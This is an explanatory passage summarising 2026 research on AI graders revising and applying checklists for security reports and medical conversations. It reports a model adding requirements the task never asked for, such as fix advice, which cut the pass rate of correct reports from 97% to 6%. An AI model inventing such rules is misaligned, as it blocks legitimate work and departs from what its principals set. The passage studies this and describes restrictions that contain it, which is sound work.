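AI graders can change their criteria even without new evidence. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve checklists for grading reports on computer security. A report had to pass every check. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a hand-written checklist four times for gaps and ambiguities, and added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. By contrast, a single revision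 based on 36 reports with known verdicts raised the pass rate of a different, model-written checklist from 6% to more than 80%.

The researchers then restricted what a reviewing model could change. The model could not alter checks that came from people or from reports with known verdicts. It also could not delete the only check that caught a flawed report, or add a check that failed a correct one. With these restrictions, nine of ten series of revisions stayed within five points of their starting quality.

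An AI grader may not apply new criteria when it is given them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for medical conversations, so every verdict should have changed. Instead, the verdict stayed the same in 83% of cases with Gemma and 68% with LLaMA. Some of the reversals may have been flawed, since a small model wrote them. The Claude graders that Asgari and colleagues tested also followed their checklists much more closely. Before re-grading a whole test, an agent should try the new criteria on a few old submissions whose verdicts ought to change, and check that they do.
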